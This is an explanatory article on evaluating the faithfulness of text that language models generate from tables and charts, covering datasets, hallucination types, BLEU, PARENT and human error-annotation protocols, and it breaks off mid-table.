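# Measuring the faithfulness of text that language models write from tables and charts

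## The task and why its errors can be checked

Data-to-text generation is the task of writing text from structured data, such as a table, database records, a time series or a knowledge graph. Chart-to-text generation is the related task of captioning, summarizing or describing a chart from its image, its underlying data table or both. Language models now do both tasks, usually fluently, but some of their statements contradict the data or have no basis in it. Researchers call a text faithful if the source supports every statement in it, and they call an unsupported statement a hallucination. Because the source is small and complete, a person or a program can check each statement against it. This makes the two tasks a useful test of whether models produce only statements that their source supports.

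### Inputs, outputs and users

The data take several forms. A record is one labelled fact from a database, for example that a basketball player scored 50 points. A triple is a fact in three parts (subject, property and object), such as "John E Blaha, birthplace, San Antonio". Triples that share subjects and objects form a knowledge graph. A time series is a list of values with their dates. Given three triples about Blaha, a system should write a sentence or two saying that he was born in San Antonio on 26 August 1942 and worked as a fighter pilot.

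With larger inputs, the system also has to choose which data to mention. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, separate this problem of what to say from the problem of how to say it. Older systems solved the two in separate modules. A neural network usually handles both at once, so there may be no intermediate list of chosen facts to inspect, and checking has to start from the finished text.

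Kantharaj, Leong and colleagues (2022) distinguish two versions of the task for charts in *Chart-to-Text*. In one, the model receives the data table behind the chart. In the other, it has to work from the image, which they consider harder and more realistic, since most charts online are images without a table. Current systems for the second version are often vision-language models, which take both images and text as input.

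These texts include weather forecasts, match reports, descriptions of phones and captions for charts of health statistics. Chart summaries can help authors write articles and help search engines index documents. They matter more to people with visual disabilities, who can use a screen reader, a program that reads text aloud. Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2023) note in *VisText* that a caption or similar description is often these readers' only access to the data. A blind reader who hears a wrong caption cannot catch the mistake by looking at the chart.

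### The main test sets

Six collections of inputs recur in the research. Wiseman and colleagues built RotoWire, which pairs the statistics of about 4,900 professional basketball games with summaries by professional writers. Each game has 628 records on average, and a summary is about 337 words long. WebNLG has far smaller inputs. To build it, Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017, *The WebNLG Challenge*) paired sets of one to seven triples from DBpedia, a knowledge graph built from Wikipedia, with texts that express their content. It contains 25,298 such pairs in 15 categories, including astronauts, airports and food.

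*ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lies between the two. The task is to write one sentence about a few cells that annotators have highlighted in a Wikipedia table. The median table has 87 cells, three of them highlighted, and there are more than 120,000 training examples. Annotators made the example sentences by taking sentences from Wikipedia and deleting whatever the table did not support.

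The Chart-to-Text collection of Kantharaj and colleagues contains 34,811 charts from Statista, an online statistics platform, and 9,285 from the Pew Research Center, each with a human-written summary. The Statista charts come with their data tables, but only 143 of the Pew charts do. Later studies usually test models on a held-out portion of the collection. *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* (2024), for example, used 5,222 Statista charts and 1,393 Pew charts.

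VisText reuses the Statista tables. Tang and colleagues redrew them as simple bar, line and area charts with a single data series, and assembled 12,441 pairs of charts and captions. Each chart exists as an image, as a table and as a scene graph, a text listing of the position and content of every element in the drawing. A template produced the part of each caption that describes the axes, and crowdworkers wrote the rest, under instructions to describe trends and patterns without using background knowledge.

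In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) built the Quintd-1 dataset by downloading 100 test inputs in each of five domains: five-day weather data, phone specifications, ice hockey results, time series of health statistics, and Wikidata entities with two to ten properties each. They collected new data partly because models may have seen published test sets during training. Quintd-1 has no reference texts (examples of good output).

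### A worked example

Suppose that an invented museum publishes its yearly attendance.

| Year | Visitors |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 41,200 |
| 2022 | 52,700 |
| 2023 | 64,300 |
| 2024 | 61,800 |

The museum also publishes a bar chart of the same data. Its axis has a label every 20,000 visitors, and the bars have no numbers on them.

```
2021 |█████████████████████
2022 |██████████████████████████
2023 |████████████████████████████████
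2024 |███████████████████████████████
     +---------+---------+---------+---------+
     0      20,000    40,000    60,000    80,000
```

A language model that receives the table or the chart might write these five sentences.

| No. | Generated sentence | Result of checking it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attendance was highest in 2023, with 64,300 visitors. | Correct |
| 2 | In 2022 the museum had 57,200 visitors. | Wrong number: the table has 52,700 |
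| 3 | Attendance rose every year from 2021 to 2024. | Wrong trend: it fell in 2024 |
| 4 | Attendance rose in 2023 because the museum opened a new wing. | Unsupported cause: the rise is in the data, the wing is not |
| 5 | Attendance has grown by half since 2021. | True but misleading |

The arithmetic in sentence 5 is right, since 61,800 divided by 41,200 is exactly 1.5. But if that sentence is the only remark about recent attendance, a reader will probably conclude that attendance is still growing, when it fell by 2,500 in the latest year.

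### Faithfulness and truth

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines faithfulness as consistency with the source and distinguishes it from factuality, which is agreement with facts about the world. A text can have either property without the other. If a clerk at the museum mistyped the 2023 figure and the real number was 46,300, sentence 1 is false but still faithful, because it repeats what is in the table. If the museum did open a new wing in 2023 and visitors came for it, sentence 4 is true but still unfaithful.

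The distinction came into wide use through work on summarizing news articles. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argued that a summary may add background knowledge as long as it is correct. They found hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries they studied, and over 90% of the material missing from the article was wrong. Those figures describe summarization systems from 2020 and do not carry over to current models. For data-to-text generation, Ji and colleagues report very low tolerance for unsupported content, even when it might be true.

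Some researchers test the difference between faithfulness and truth by giving systems false data. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization* (Mille, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024) describes one such test from GEM, a research initiative on evaluating text generation. The test uses a factual, a counterfactual and a fictional version of each set of triples. The counterfactual version swaps names and values for others of the same kind. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that assigns Barack Obama's birth year, 1961, to Lady Gaga. A faithful text has to state that Lady Gaga was born in 1961. A model that instead writes her real birth year, learned in training, fails the task even though its statement is true.

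Faithfulness also differs from coverage, which is how much of the source's important content the text reports. Sedoc and colleagues had evaluators score the two separately, as "no additions" and "no omissions". A text containing only sentence 1 is entirely faithful, though it leaves out three of the four years.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations into two types. A hallucination is intrinsic if the source contradicts the statement, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. The definitions rest on entailment, the relation in which one thing guarantees that another is true. Write *D* for the data and *s* for a statement in the text:

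- *s* is supported if *D* entails *s*;
- *s* is an intrinsic hallucination if *D* entails that *s* is false;
- *s* is an extrinsic hallucination if *D* entails neither.

Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, applies this kind of analysis to a weather report whose input specifies only that the temperature is above 22 degrees. "Above 21 degrees" follows from the input. "Below 22 degrees" contradicts the input, so it is an intrinsic error. "Above 23 degrees" may or may not be true, so it is an extrinsic error. Van Deemter also considers whether the text entails the data, as it should if the task is to express everything in the data. This second requirement has to be weaker for a summary or a caption, which reports only the most important content.

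In the museum example, the wrong number and the wrong trend are intrinsic hallucinations, and the claim about the new wing is an extrinsic one. The sentence about growth by half is neither, because it follows from the table.

Other studies define these words differently. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material in the source and extrinsic if it adds material from outside. The number 57,200 appears nowhere in the table, so an annotator following their definitions could reasonably call it extrinsic. *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) uses "hallucination errors" only for invented information that does not directly contradict the triples and is also missing from the reference text. The museum text has one hallucination under that rule, the new wing, and three under the definitions of Ji and colleagues.

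### Why checking is feasible

When a language model answers an open question or writes an essay, it is hard to identify a source that the text should match. As van Deemter points out, an evaluator then has to judge whether the text is objectively true, which may be impossible to do with certainty. The source for the museum text is four numbers, so an evaluator who has never heard of the museum can check all five sentences. The first two need a lookup, the claim that attendance rose every year needs three comparisons, and the claim that it grew by half needs one division. The evaluator can reject the claim about a new wing because the table has no entry about buildings.

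Larger inputs take longer to check, but the procedure is the same. Wiseman and colleagues chose basketball partly because game summaries mainly convey what is in the database, which makes it reasonable to judge a generated summary by its fidelity to the records. The argument is weaker for texts whose readers expect background and commentary, because a good writer would add information that is not in the data.

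### Where checking is still hard

Much of what a text states is inferred from the data. The annotators of ToTTo could treat a phrase as supported if the table stated it or if it followed logically. When Parikh and colleagues had three annotators mark the supporting cells, all three chose exactly the same set 73.74% of the time. When the annotators then deleted unsupported phrases, they often disagreed about verbs. For example, a table of results that lists an athlete, a championship and a position has no verbs, so a reader has to decide whether it supports "competed", "qualified" or "struggled".

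Other inferences are likely but not certain. Kasner and Dušek told their annotators to mark a fact as not checkable if it was probably true but could not be derived from the data. In their example, the data give the colours and display size of a Nokia phone, and the text adds that the phone is produced in Finland. This rule makes that an error, though many readers would accept it. They were more lenient about precision. They told the language model they used as a second evaluator not to count rounded values as errors, so "about 64,000 visitors" would be acceptable. Both rules are sensible, but a study with different conventions would count different errors in the same text.

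Vague words have no exact truth conditions. Van Deemter asks whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 degrees. Words for trends are vague in the same way. Museum attendance fell by 3.9% in 2024, and most people would accept "fell slightly" and reject "fell sharply", though the table doesn't define the boundary between them. A chart can also change this judgement, since the same fall looks steep on an axis that starts at 60,000. Tang and colleagues found a caption that described the sales growth of the retailer Sam's Club as "steadily decreasing", although it had fluctuated heavily as it fell.

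Errors are harder to check when the evaluator has to read values from a chart. The wrong figure for 2022 is 4,500 too high, which is less than a quarter of the distance between two labels on the museum's axis. An evaluator with the table rejects it immediately. One who has only the image must first estimate the height of the bar and then decide how large a discrepancy to accept. People who write captions face the same uncertainty. In VisText, the crowdsourced caption for a chart of coronavirus cases in Japan gives the total as approximately 160,000, although the axis description gives a maximum of 150,000. Using the table would avoid this problem, but Tang and colleagues observe that publishers rarely release one with a chart.

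Misleading statements are difficult for a different reason, because they may pass the entailment test. Van Deemter discusses half-truths, which are true statements that lead the hearer to a false conclusion, and harmful omissions, such as a forecast that leaves out a hurricane. Kasner and Dušek gave misleading statements a separate error category. In their example, a phone comes in black, blue and grey, and annotators should mark the statement that it is available in black as misleading. By the same reasoning, they should mark the sentence about the museum's growth by half, which a program that tests only for entailment would accept.

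## Why comparison with a reference text is not enough

The easiest way to score a generated text is to have a program compare it with a human-written reference text for the same source, which takes a fraction of a second. But this comparison measures similarity of wording, and a text can share nearly every word with its reference and still give a wrong figure. Many references also contain statements that the source does not support, so a model that imitates them closely will hallucinate.

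### How BLEU scores a text

The best-known measure of this kind is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) designed for machine translation. It counts n-grams, sequences of *n* consecutive words. The calculation has four steps.

1. For each length *n* from 1 to 4, count the n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a common word earns nothing extra.
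2. Divide each count by the number of n-grams of that length in the output. This gives four precisions, *p₁* to *p₄*.
3. Take the geometric mean of the four precisions.
4. Multiply by a brevity penalty (BP), which lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the reference.

```
BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1              if the output is longer than the reference
BP = e^(1 − r/c)    otherwise (r = reference length, c = output length)
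```

The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

Suppose the museum's staff wrote this reference for the attendance table: "Attendance at the museum rose from 41,200 visitors in 2021 to 52,700 in 2022 and reached a peak of 64,300 in 2023 before falling slightly to 61,800 in 2024." Now take three outputs. The first copies the reference but gets one digit wrong, giving 57,700 instead of 52,700. The second copies it but swaps the years 2022 and 2023, so that each gets the other's figure. The third is a correct paraphrase: "The museum had 41,200 visitors in 2021, 52,700 in 2022 and 64,300 in 2023, which was its best year. In 2024 the number went down a little, to 61,800."

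All three have 29 words, like the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1. Ignoring punctuation and capital letters, the matches are as follows.

| Output | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit | 28/29 | 26/28 | 24/27 | 22/26 | 0.91 |
| Swapped years | 29/29 | 26/28 | 21/27 | 18/26 | 0.84 |
| Correct paraphrase | 18/29 | 11/28 | 5/27 | 2/26 | 0.24 |

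The only faithful output has by far the lowest score. Replacing "falling slightly" with "rising slightly" reverses the trend but gives 0.91, the same score as a wrong digit. In practice, BLEU pools the counts over a whole test set, which makes single errors even harder to detect. In a set of 100 texts of this length that otherwise match their references, one wrong digit lowers the score by less than 0.001.

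Papineni and colleagues warned that BLEU often disagrees with human judgement on single sentences. They relied on large test sets and on several references by different translators to average out differences in style. The number of references also affects the score. One human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. RotoWire and Chart-to-Text have only one reference per input. Averaging over more texts does not make BLEU better at catching factual errors, because it gives a wrong number the same weight as a wrong preposition.

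BLEU also generally correlates poorly with human ratings outside machine translation. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Most were 0.70 or higher for whole machine translation systems, but they were generally low for systems that generate text from other inputs, both for whole systems and for individual texts. Even within German-to-English news translation, the correlation ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013. Reiter concluded that the evidence does not support using BLEU outside translation or for scoring individual texts.

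### Extracting facts and checking them against the records

To address the limits of comparison with a reference text, Wiseman and colleagues introduced, along with their RotoWire dataset, a method that extracts facts from the generated text and looks them up in the database. A program first finds every pair of an entity and a value in a sentence, such as "Miami Heat" and "95". A trained classifier then predicts how the two are related, if at all. The result is a record such as (Miami Heat, 95, points).

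*D* is the set of records in the database, *E(y)* is the set extracted from the output, and *E(r)* is the set extracted from the reference. Vertical bars denote the number of records in a set.

```
Relation generation precision  =  |E(y) ∩ D| / |E(y)|
Content selection precision    =  |E(y) ∩ E(r)| / |E(y)|
Content selection recall       =  |E(y) ∩ E(r)| / |E(r)|
```

Of the three measures, only relation generation measures faithfulness, because it compares the output with the data. Content selection checks whether the output includes the same facts as the human-written reference, which is closer to measuring coverage. ChartFI, a later evaluation method for charts, also uses references to measure coverage. Content ordering compares the order of the facts in the output and the reference by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other.

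These measures changed the ranking of systems. A program that filled in fixed sentence templates had a BLEU score of 6.87, but 99% of its extracted records were correct. The neural model with the highest BLEU score, 14.46, had 71% of its extracted records correct.

Relation generation also ranks the three museum outputs correctly. With a perfect extractor, the paraphrase yields four records that are all in the table, so its precision is 1. The text with the wrong digit scores 3/4, and the text with swapped years scores 2/4.

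It does much worse on the five-sentence museum text from the previous section. Only two of those sentences pair a year with a figure. One correctly gives 64,300 visitors in 2023, and the other wrongly gives 57,200 in 2022, so the precision is 50%. The claims that attendance rose every year and that a new wing caused the rise in 2023 yield no records, so they do not affect the score. Deleting the sentence with the wrong number would raise the precision to 100% but leave both hallucinations in place.

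Real extractors add errors of their own. The one that Wiseman and colleagues trained was over 90% accurate, but it found only about 60% of the relations it should have. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, tested an extended version of this extractor on 21 generated basketball stories in which people had marked 418 errors. It detected 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names. It could not detect any other type of error, so it found about a quarter of the total. It also raised false alarms, as 43% of the number errors it reported were not in the human annotation.

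The measure misses these errors because the text states facts in a different form from the data. For example, "double-double" means that a player reached ten or more in exactly two statistics. The systems almost always used the term wrongly, but no single record contains it. One story gave a first-half score of 64–52, but the database had points only by quarter and for the whole game. Thomson and Reiter point out that researchers had reported relation generation scores above 90%, which mean little if the measure misses most errors.

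### PARENT

Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, compared n-grams, as BLEU does, but used the table as well as the reference. One of their examples is a biography of the musician Michael Dahlquist. The reference describes him as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but the table does not mention a band. An output that calls him a drummer in "the California band Grateful Dead" has a BLEU score of 0.79. An output that correctly calls him a drummer from Seattle, Washington, scores only 0.73 because its wording is further from the reference.

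The measure PARENT gives credit for an n-gram if it occurs in the reference or if the table seems to support it. In the simpler of its two versions, the support *w(g)* for an n-gram *g* is the share of its words that occur anywhere in the table, including the column names.

```
w(g)    =  words of g that occur in the table / words in g
credit  =  1 if g occurs in the reference, otherwise w(g)
P_n     =  total credit of the output's n-grams / number of n-grams
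P       =  (P_1 × P_2 × P_3 × P_4)^(1/4)

R       =  R_ref^(1−λ) × R_table^λ
PARENT  =  2PR / (P + R)
```

*P* is the precision and *R* the recall. *R_ref* measures how much of the reference the output reproduces, with little weight on the parts that the table does not support. *R_table* is the average share of each table value that appears in the output, and λ sets the balance between *R_ref* and *R_table*. With these changes, the sentence with the invented band scores 0.76 and the correct sentence 0.84.

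The museum text with swapped years contains the false phrase "52,700 in 2023", which does not occur in the reference. Two of the phrase's three words occur in the table, so it still receives a credit of 2/3. Repeating this calculation for every n-gram gives the precision *P* in the last column.

| Output | BLEU | Relation generation precision | PARENT precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
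| Swapped years | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Correct paraphrase | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

PARENT doubles the score of the paraphrase, but it also raises the score of the text with swapped years, so the texts are still ranked in the wrong order. The recall term *R_table* detects the wrong digit, because one of the four figures is missing from the text, but its score for the swapped years is perfect, because all four figures appear somewhere. PARENT is therefore better at detecting words that are not in the table, such as the name of an invented band, than table values in the wrong place. Dhingra and colleagues also note that it does not recognize paraphrases of the table.

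PARENT was tested on WikiBio, a dataset of short Wikipedia biographies with their tables. People made 8,800 comparisons between pairs of texts from 16 models and the references. PARENT's average correlation with the resulting ranking of models was 0.84, against 0.70 for relation generation, 0.48 for BLEU and −0.03 for ROUGE, another common word-overlap measure. But on individual pairs, PARENT gave the higher score to the text the human judge preferred only about 60% of the time, compared with 56% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. The judges weighed naturalness and informativeness as well as faithfulness, so the high correlation does not show that PARENT measures faithfulness in particular.

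Later versions rely more on the table. For ToTTo, Parikh and colleagues gave the additional recall credit only for the highlighted cells. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes PARENT-T, which scores the output against the table alone. A bad reference therefore can't affect the score, but a version that counts shared words would still give credit for the swapped years.

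### Unsupported content in the references

BLEU and content selection depend on the reference being a good description of the source, which it often is not. Dhingra and colleagues had three people judge each reference in a sample from WikiBio, and by majority vote 62% of the references contained information that the table did not support. Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, found that about 40% of the content of RotoWire summaries does not correspond to any record. In a sample of 30 summaries, 44% of such statements concerned past games, such as a player's return after missing 11 games with a knee injury, and 21% concerned the schedule. The sports journalists who wrote the summaries knew these things from other sources.

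Chart summaries have the same problem. In *Faithful Chart Summarization with ChaTS-Pi*, Krichene, Piccinno and colleagues (2024) asked ten volunteers to check summaries of 60 Statista charts sentence by sentence. The chart did not support 40% of the sentences in the human-written references (on average, 1.0 of 2.5 per summary) and about 25% of those written by the language model PaLM-2 (1.1 of 4.3). Only one volunteer judged each summary in the main survey, though pairs of raters had agreed substantially in a trial.

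Lim, Ahn and Kim (2025) explain in *ChartCap* how reference captions come to include information that is not in the chart. Most datasets of real charts take each caption from the document in which the chart appeared, and the document's author wrote it with the rest of the text in mind. In their comparison of public datasets, all four that consist entirely of real charts contained such outside information.

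With a reference of this kind, a faithful output loses points for leaving out facts that are not in the source data, and an invented statement gains points if its wording resembles the reference. Wang observes that an invented fact can raise BLEU without lowering the relation generation score, because that metric's extractor finds no record in it. Krichene and colleagues counted a PaLM-2 summary as unfaithful if it had any unsupported sentence. BLEU's correlation with these labels was only 0.15, which was not statistically significant. PARENT's correlation was −0.30, so summaries with higher scores tended to be less faithful, but it was +0.28 on a different set of summaries of the same charts.

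Similarity to a reference is also a doubtful goal when readers prefer the model's text. In a study by Dhingra and colleagues, judges ranked text from the best neural model above the WikiBio references. Lim and colleagues found that people preferred captions from their trained models to the human-written captions in VisText and Chart-to-Text.

### What happens when the references are cleaned

Models are trained on the same kind of human-written text that is used to evaluate them, so unsupported content in that text also affects what they learn. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues, 2023) reports that 20 of 50 human-written summaries from an earlier, smaller collection of Statista charts contained information that was not in the chart. In a typical case, a model trained on the collection summarised a chart about angry behaviour by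 American drivers. It gave a correct figure and then added that everyone in the survey had a valid US driving licence, which the chart does not show.

To test whether such material causes hallucination, they made a corrupted copy of AutoChart, a dataset whose summaries contain no unsupported statements. They added a sentence generated by the language model GPT-2 to each summary. They then fine-tuned (further trained) T5, a pretrained language model, on each version. They found no hallucinations in 50 outputs from the model trained on clean summaries, and 27 extrinsic hallucinations in 50 outputs from the other. As a side effect, 43 of those latter 50 outputs were also repetitive. The two models differed only in their training summaries, so the added sentences must have caused the hallucinations.

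They then cleaned the real training data with an entailment model, a type of program that other researchers had already used to check generated text. The procedure was simple:

1. Write the chart's title, axis labels and values as one line of text.
2. Split the human-written summary into sentences.
3. Have the entailment model estimate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the chart text supports each sentence.
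4. Delete every sentence that scores 0.3 or less.

The filter handled 69 of 100 sampled summaries correctly. A different threshold would not have helped much. According to an appendix to *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, supported sentences scored 0.89 on average and unsupported ones 0.087, so few scores lay near the cut-off.

Even so, the effect on the outputs was large. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found hallucinations in 18 of 50 outputs from a model trained on the original summaries, and in 4 of 50 after filtering. They also had 25 native English speakers rate 50 summaries from each model, with five people rating each summary.

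| Measure | Original training data | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Values correct | 56% | 76% |
| Contains outside information | 38% | 17% |
| Informativeness (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.60 |
| BLEU | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| ROUGE-2 | 44.8 | 43.7 |

The first two differences are statistically significant, but the difference in informativeness is not. In the filtered model's output, the raters found outside information 17% of the time and the researchers 8%, but both groups saw a clear improvement. The reference-based scores barely reflected this improvement. BLEU rose by 0.3 points, and ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, fell by 1.1. Someone choosing between the two models by these scores would have no reason to prefer the more faithful one.

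A drawback of filtering is that it removes sentences without replacing them, and the model learned to write less. 28% of its summaries were a single sentence. Part of the gain in faithfulness may therefore come from the model making fewer statements.

### Higher BLEU with lower entailment

A model's output can even become more similar to the references while the table supports less of it. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026) compared autoregressive models, which write one word after another, with diffusion models, which start from a sequence of blanks and fill it in over many steps. They gave the models only the highlighted cells from 500 ToTTo examples. The autoregressive models were GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are old and small, so the results do not show which type of model is better. The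 more useful comparison is between two versions of the diffusion model LLaDA, the released version and one that Merimi and colleagues fine-tuned on 5,000 ToTTo examples.

Each output received a BLEU score against the reference and an entailment score, the estimated probability that the table supports the output. The prompt contained up to ten example tables, each with a human-written description.

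| Version of LLaDA | Examples in prompt | BLEU | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0 | 11.25 | 0.781 |
| Pretrained | 1 | 21.54 | 0.623 |
| Pretrained | 5 | 21.96 | 0.516 |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 12.09 | 0.726 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 24.15 | 0.355 |
| Fine-tuned | 5 | 23.91 | 0.527 |

The fine-tuned model had the highest BLEU score in the study, 24.15, and an entailment score of 0.355. The pretrained model's best BLEU score was 21.96, with an entailment score of 0.516. When given no examples, the pretrained model had a BLEU score of 11.25 but the highest entailment score of all, 0.781.

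The effect of fine-tuning is less certain than it appears from the best scores. With one example in the prompt, the drop in entailment score after fine-tuning was highly significant, but with five examples the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on both BLEU and entailment. When Merimi and colleagues compared the outputs one by one, its advantage in BLEU was not statistically significant in any setting. Adding examples to the prompt had a clearer effect. With or without fine-tuning, every prompt with examples gave a higher BLEU score and a lower entailment score than the prompt without them.

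Merimi and colleagues also hand-sorted 30 outputs per model, generated from prompts with three examples. The following counts are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Judgement | Pretrained LLaDA | Fine-tuned LLaDA |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 14 | 8 |
| Wrong person, place or other entity | 7 | 12 |
| Off topic | 3 | 3 |
| Other unsupported content | 12 | 11 |

The counts add up to more than 30, so some outputs must fall into more than one category. The counts agree in direction with the entailment scores, but a difference of six faithful outputs in samples of this size could be due to chance. None of the outputs from GPT-2 or GPT-Neo was faithful, and more of them were completely off topic.

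One of the study's examples suggests why imitating references can make a model less faithful. The input gives the year 1987, the film *Irupatham Noottandu* and the role Sagar Alias Jacky, but no actor. The reference adds the actor's name, Mohanlal. Both versions of LLaDA wrote a sentence of the same form, but one named Sivaji Ganesan as the actor and the other named "Suresh Rajikumar". A model trained on many references like this one may learn to name the actor when it describes a film role, even when the table does not.

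## How people mark errors in text written from data

Comparing generated text with a reference text misses most factual errors, so researchers also ask people to check the generated text against its data. The usual method is span annotation, in which annotators mark the exact words that contain an error, called a span, and give each span a category. The annotations show how many errors a model makes and of what kind. Researchers also use them as the correct answers when testing automatic checkers, so annotators' mistakes can make a good checker score poorly.

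### Thomson and Reiter's protocol for basketball reports

*A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* describes the five-step protocol used to annotate the basketball stories that exposed the weaknesses of relation generation. Thomson and Reiter intended the protocol as a gold standard, a careful and expensive measurement that others could use to test cheaper ones.

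1. Candidates on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, annotate a text whose errors the researchers already know. Those who find at least 70% of the errors may continue.
2. Three annotators work through each report separately. They mark every error, choose a category for it and write a correction.
3. If a sentence can be corrected in several ways, they choose the way that needs the fewest corrections.
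4. The researchers merge the three sets of marks. They ignore small differences in length, such as "Boston Celtics" and "the Boston Celtics", and fix marks that break the written rules.
5. Where the annotators still disagree, the majority decides.

The third step matters because annotators can often mark the same error in more than one place. Suppose a report credits Lou Williams with Solomon Hill's 30 points and 6 rebounds. An annotator could correct both numbers or only the name, but under the rule this counts as one name error.

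Of the 18 people who tried the screening test, ten made no real effort, four failed, and four passed. One of those who passed took no further work, and the other three annotated all 21 reports. All three were men aged 30 to 60 who regularly watched or played basketball. Thomson and Reiter also tried using five annotators, which cost more and changed the results little.

Each person took 20 to 30 minutes to annotate a report of about 300 words and earned US$8. Three annotators cost about $30 per report, including Amazon's fees, and the researchers spent another 30 minutes on each report.

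The protocol has six error categories. Thomson and Reiter had tried more linguistic ones, such as "incorrect referring expression", but some annotators struggled to understand them.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A wrong figure, in digits or words | A first-half score of 59 that was really 46 |
| Name | A wrong person, team, place or day of the week | "Monday" for a game on Wednesday |
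| Word | Any other wrong word | "Out-scored", for the team that was behind |
| Context | A phrase that leads the reader to a false conclusion | A player "added 15 points" in a passage about the opposing team |
| Not checkable | A statement that nobody can check, or that would take too long to check | A player's scoring average up to that point in the season |
| Other | Anything else, as a last resort | A nonsensical phrase |

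The annotators found about 20 errors per report, or roughly one every 15 words. Of the 418 errors, 184 were wrong numbers, 105 wrong names, 80 wrong words, 19 context errors, six uncheckable statements and three "other". For the remaining 21, no majority of annotators chose the same category. The reports came from three neural systems built between 2017 and 2020, so these counts are weak evidence about current models. Thomson and Reiter estimated that sports reports would need to average less than one error each to be publishable, and that medical reports would need to average less than 0.001 to support clinical decisions.

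In a larger round of annotation, reported in *Generation Challenges*, Thomson and Reiter (2021) had three annotators mark 90 reports. The 60 they analysed contained 1,214 errors, again about 20 per report. Name errors rose sharply in the last sentence of a report, which usually announced the next game. The systems had no data about that game, so the opponent and day they gave were usually wrong. People also make factual mistakes, and *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) examined both human-written and system-generated text.

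The 2021 study also tested a cheaper procedure from Laval University, in which a program highlighted possible errors and one person then used the highlights to annotate the report. On 30 reports, this procedure found 84% of the errors in the three-person annotation, and 88% of the errors it marked were in that annotation. It found only 24% of the uncheckable statements.

### False statements and unsupported statements

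Thomson and Reiter asked their annotators to mark statements that are false in the real world, even though the systems wrote from a fixed set of data. If a system has no information about the next game but writes that the Phoenix Suns will play in Boston, the annotators mark no error as long as the Suns do play there next. They also accept reasonable guesses that turn out to be right. The Memphis Grizzlies almost always play their home games in Memphis, so a report may give Memphis as the location of a home game even if the data do not.

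Thomson and Reiter thought this rule was closer to what users want. It is also easier for annotators who know the sport, because they can use any website they trust without asking whether the system had the same information. To keep the work manageable, the 2021 instructions limited them to looking at four earlier games, so a player's average for the season so far counts as not checkable.

Under this rule, the protocol measures truth, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. The difference was probably small for the basketball systems, because most of their guesses were wrong. It could be larger for a model that learned many true facts in training and adds them to its text. Those additions would be unfaithful, but annotators following this protocol would not mark them.

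### Kasner and Dušek's four categories

Kasner and Dušek based their scheme on this protocol but asked annotators to compare the text with the data alone. They also reduced the number of categories to four, to make the boundaries clearer and to improve agreement:

- *incorrect*: the statement contradicts the data;
- *not checkable*: the data do not show whether the statement is true;
- *misleading*: the statement gives a false impression in its context;
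- *other*: the text has another problem, such as bad grammar, repetition or irrelevant content.

The first two categories correspond closely to intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Wrong names, numbers and words all count as incorrect. A statement is "not checkable" here if the data do not contain it, even if it is well known and easy to confirm online. In the basketball protocol, a statement is "not checkable" if an annotator cannot find out whether it is true with reasonable effort. Counts of "not checkable" errors from the two schemes are therefore not comparable.

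The work was also much faster. Kasner and Dušek hired 100 people through Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform, and each annotated 20 texts in a median time of 47 minutes. They spent a little over two minutes on each text and earned about 35 pence for it. The texts were shorter than the basketball reports, and the annotators saw the data as tables or interactive graphs. They needed a record of approved work on the platform, but Kasner and Dušek describe no test like the one for the basketball annotators. The study had 2,000 texts to cover and used one annotator for each, so a majority vote could not correct an individual's mistakes.

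### The museum text under both schemes

The five sentences about museum attendance show how the choice of scheme affects the result.

| Sentence | Basketball protocol | Kasner and Dušek's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance was highest in 2023, with 64,300 visitors. | No error | No error |
| In 2022 the museum had 57,200 visitors. | Number error: "57,200" | Incorrect: "57,200" |
| Attendance rose every year from 2021 to 2024. | Number error: "2024" | Incorrect: "rose every year" |
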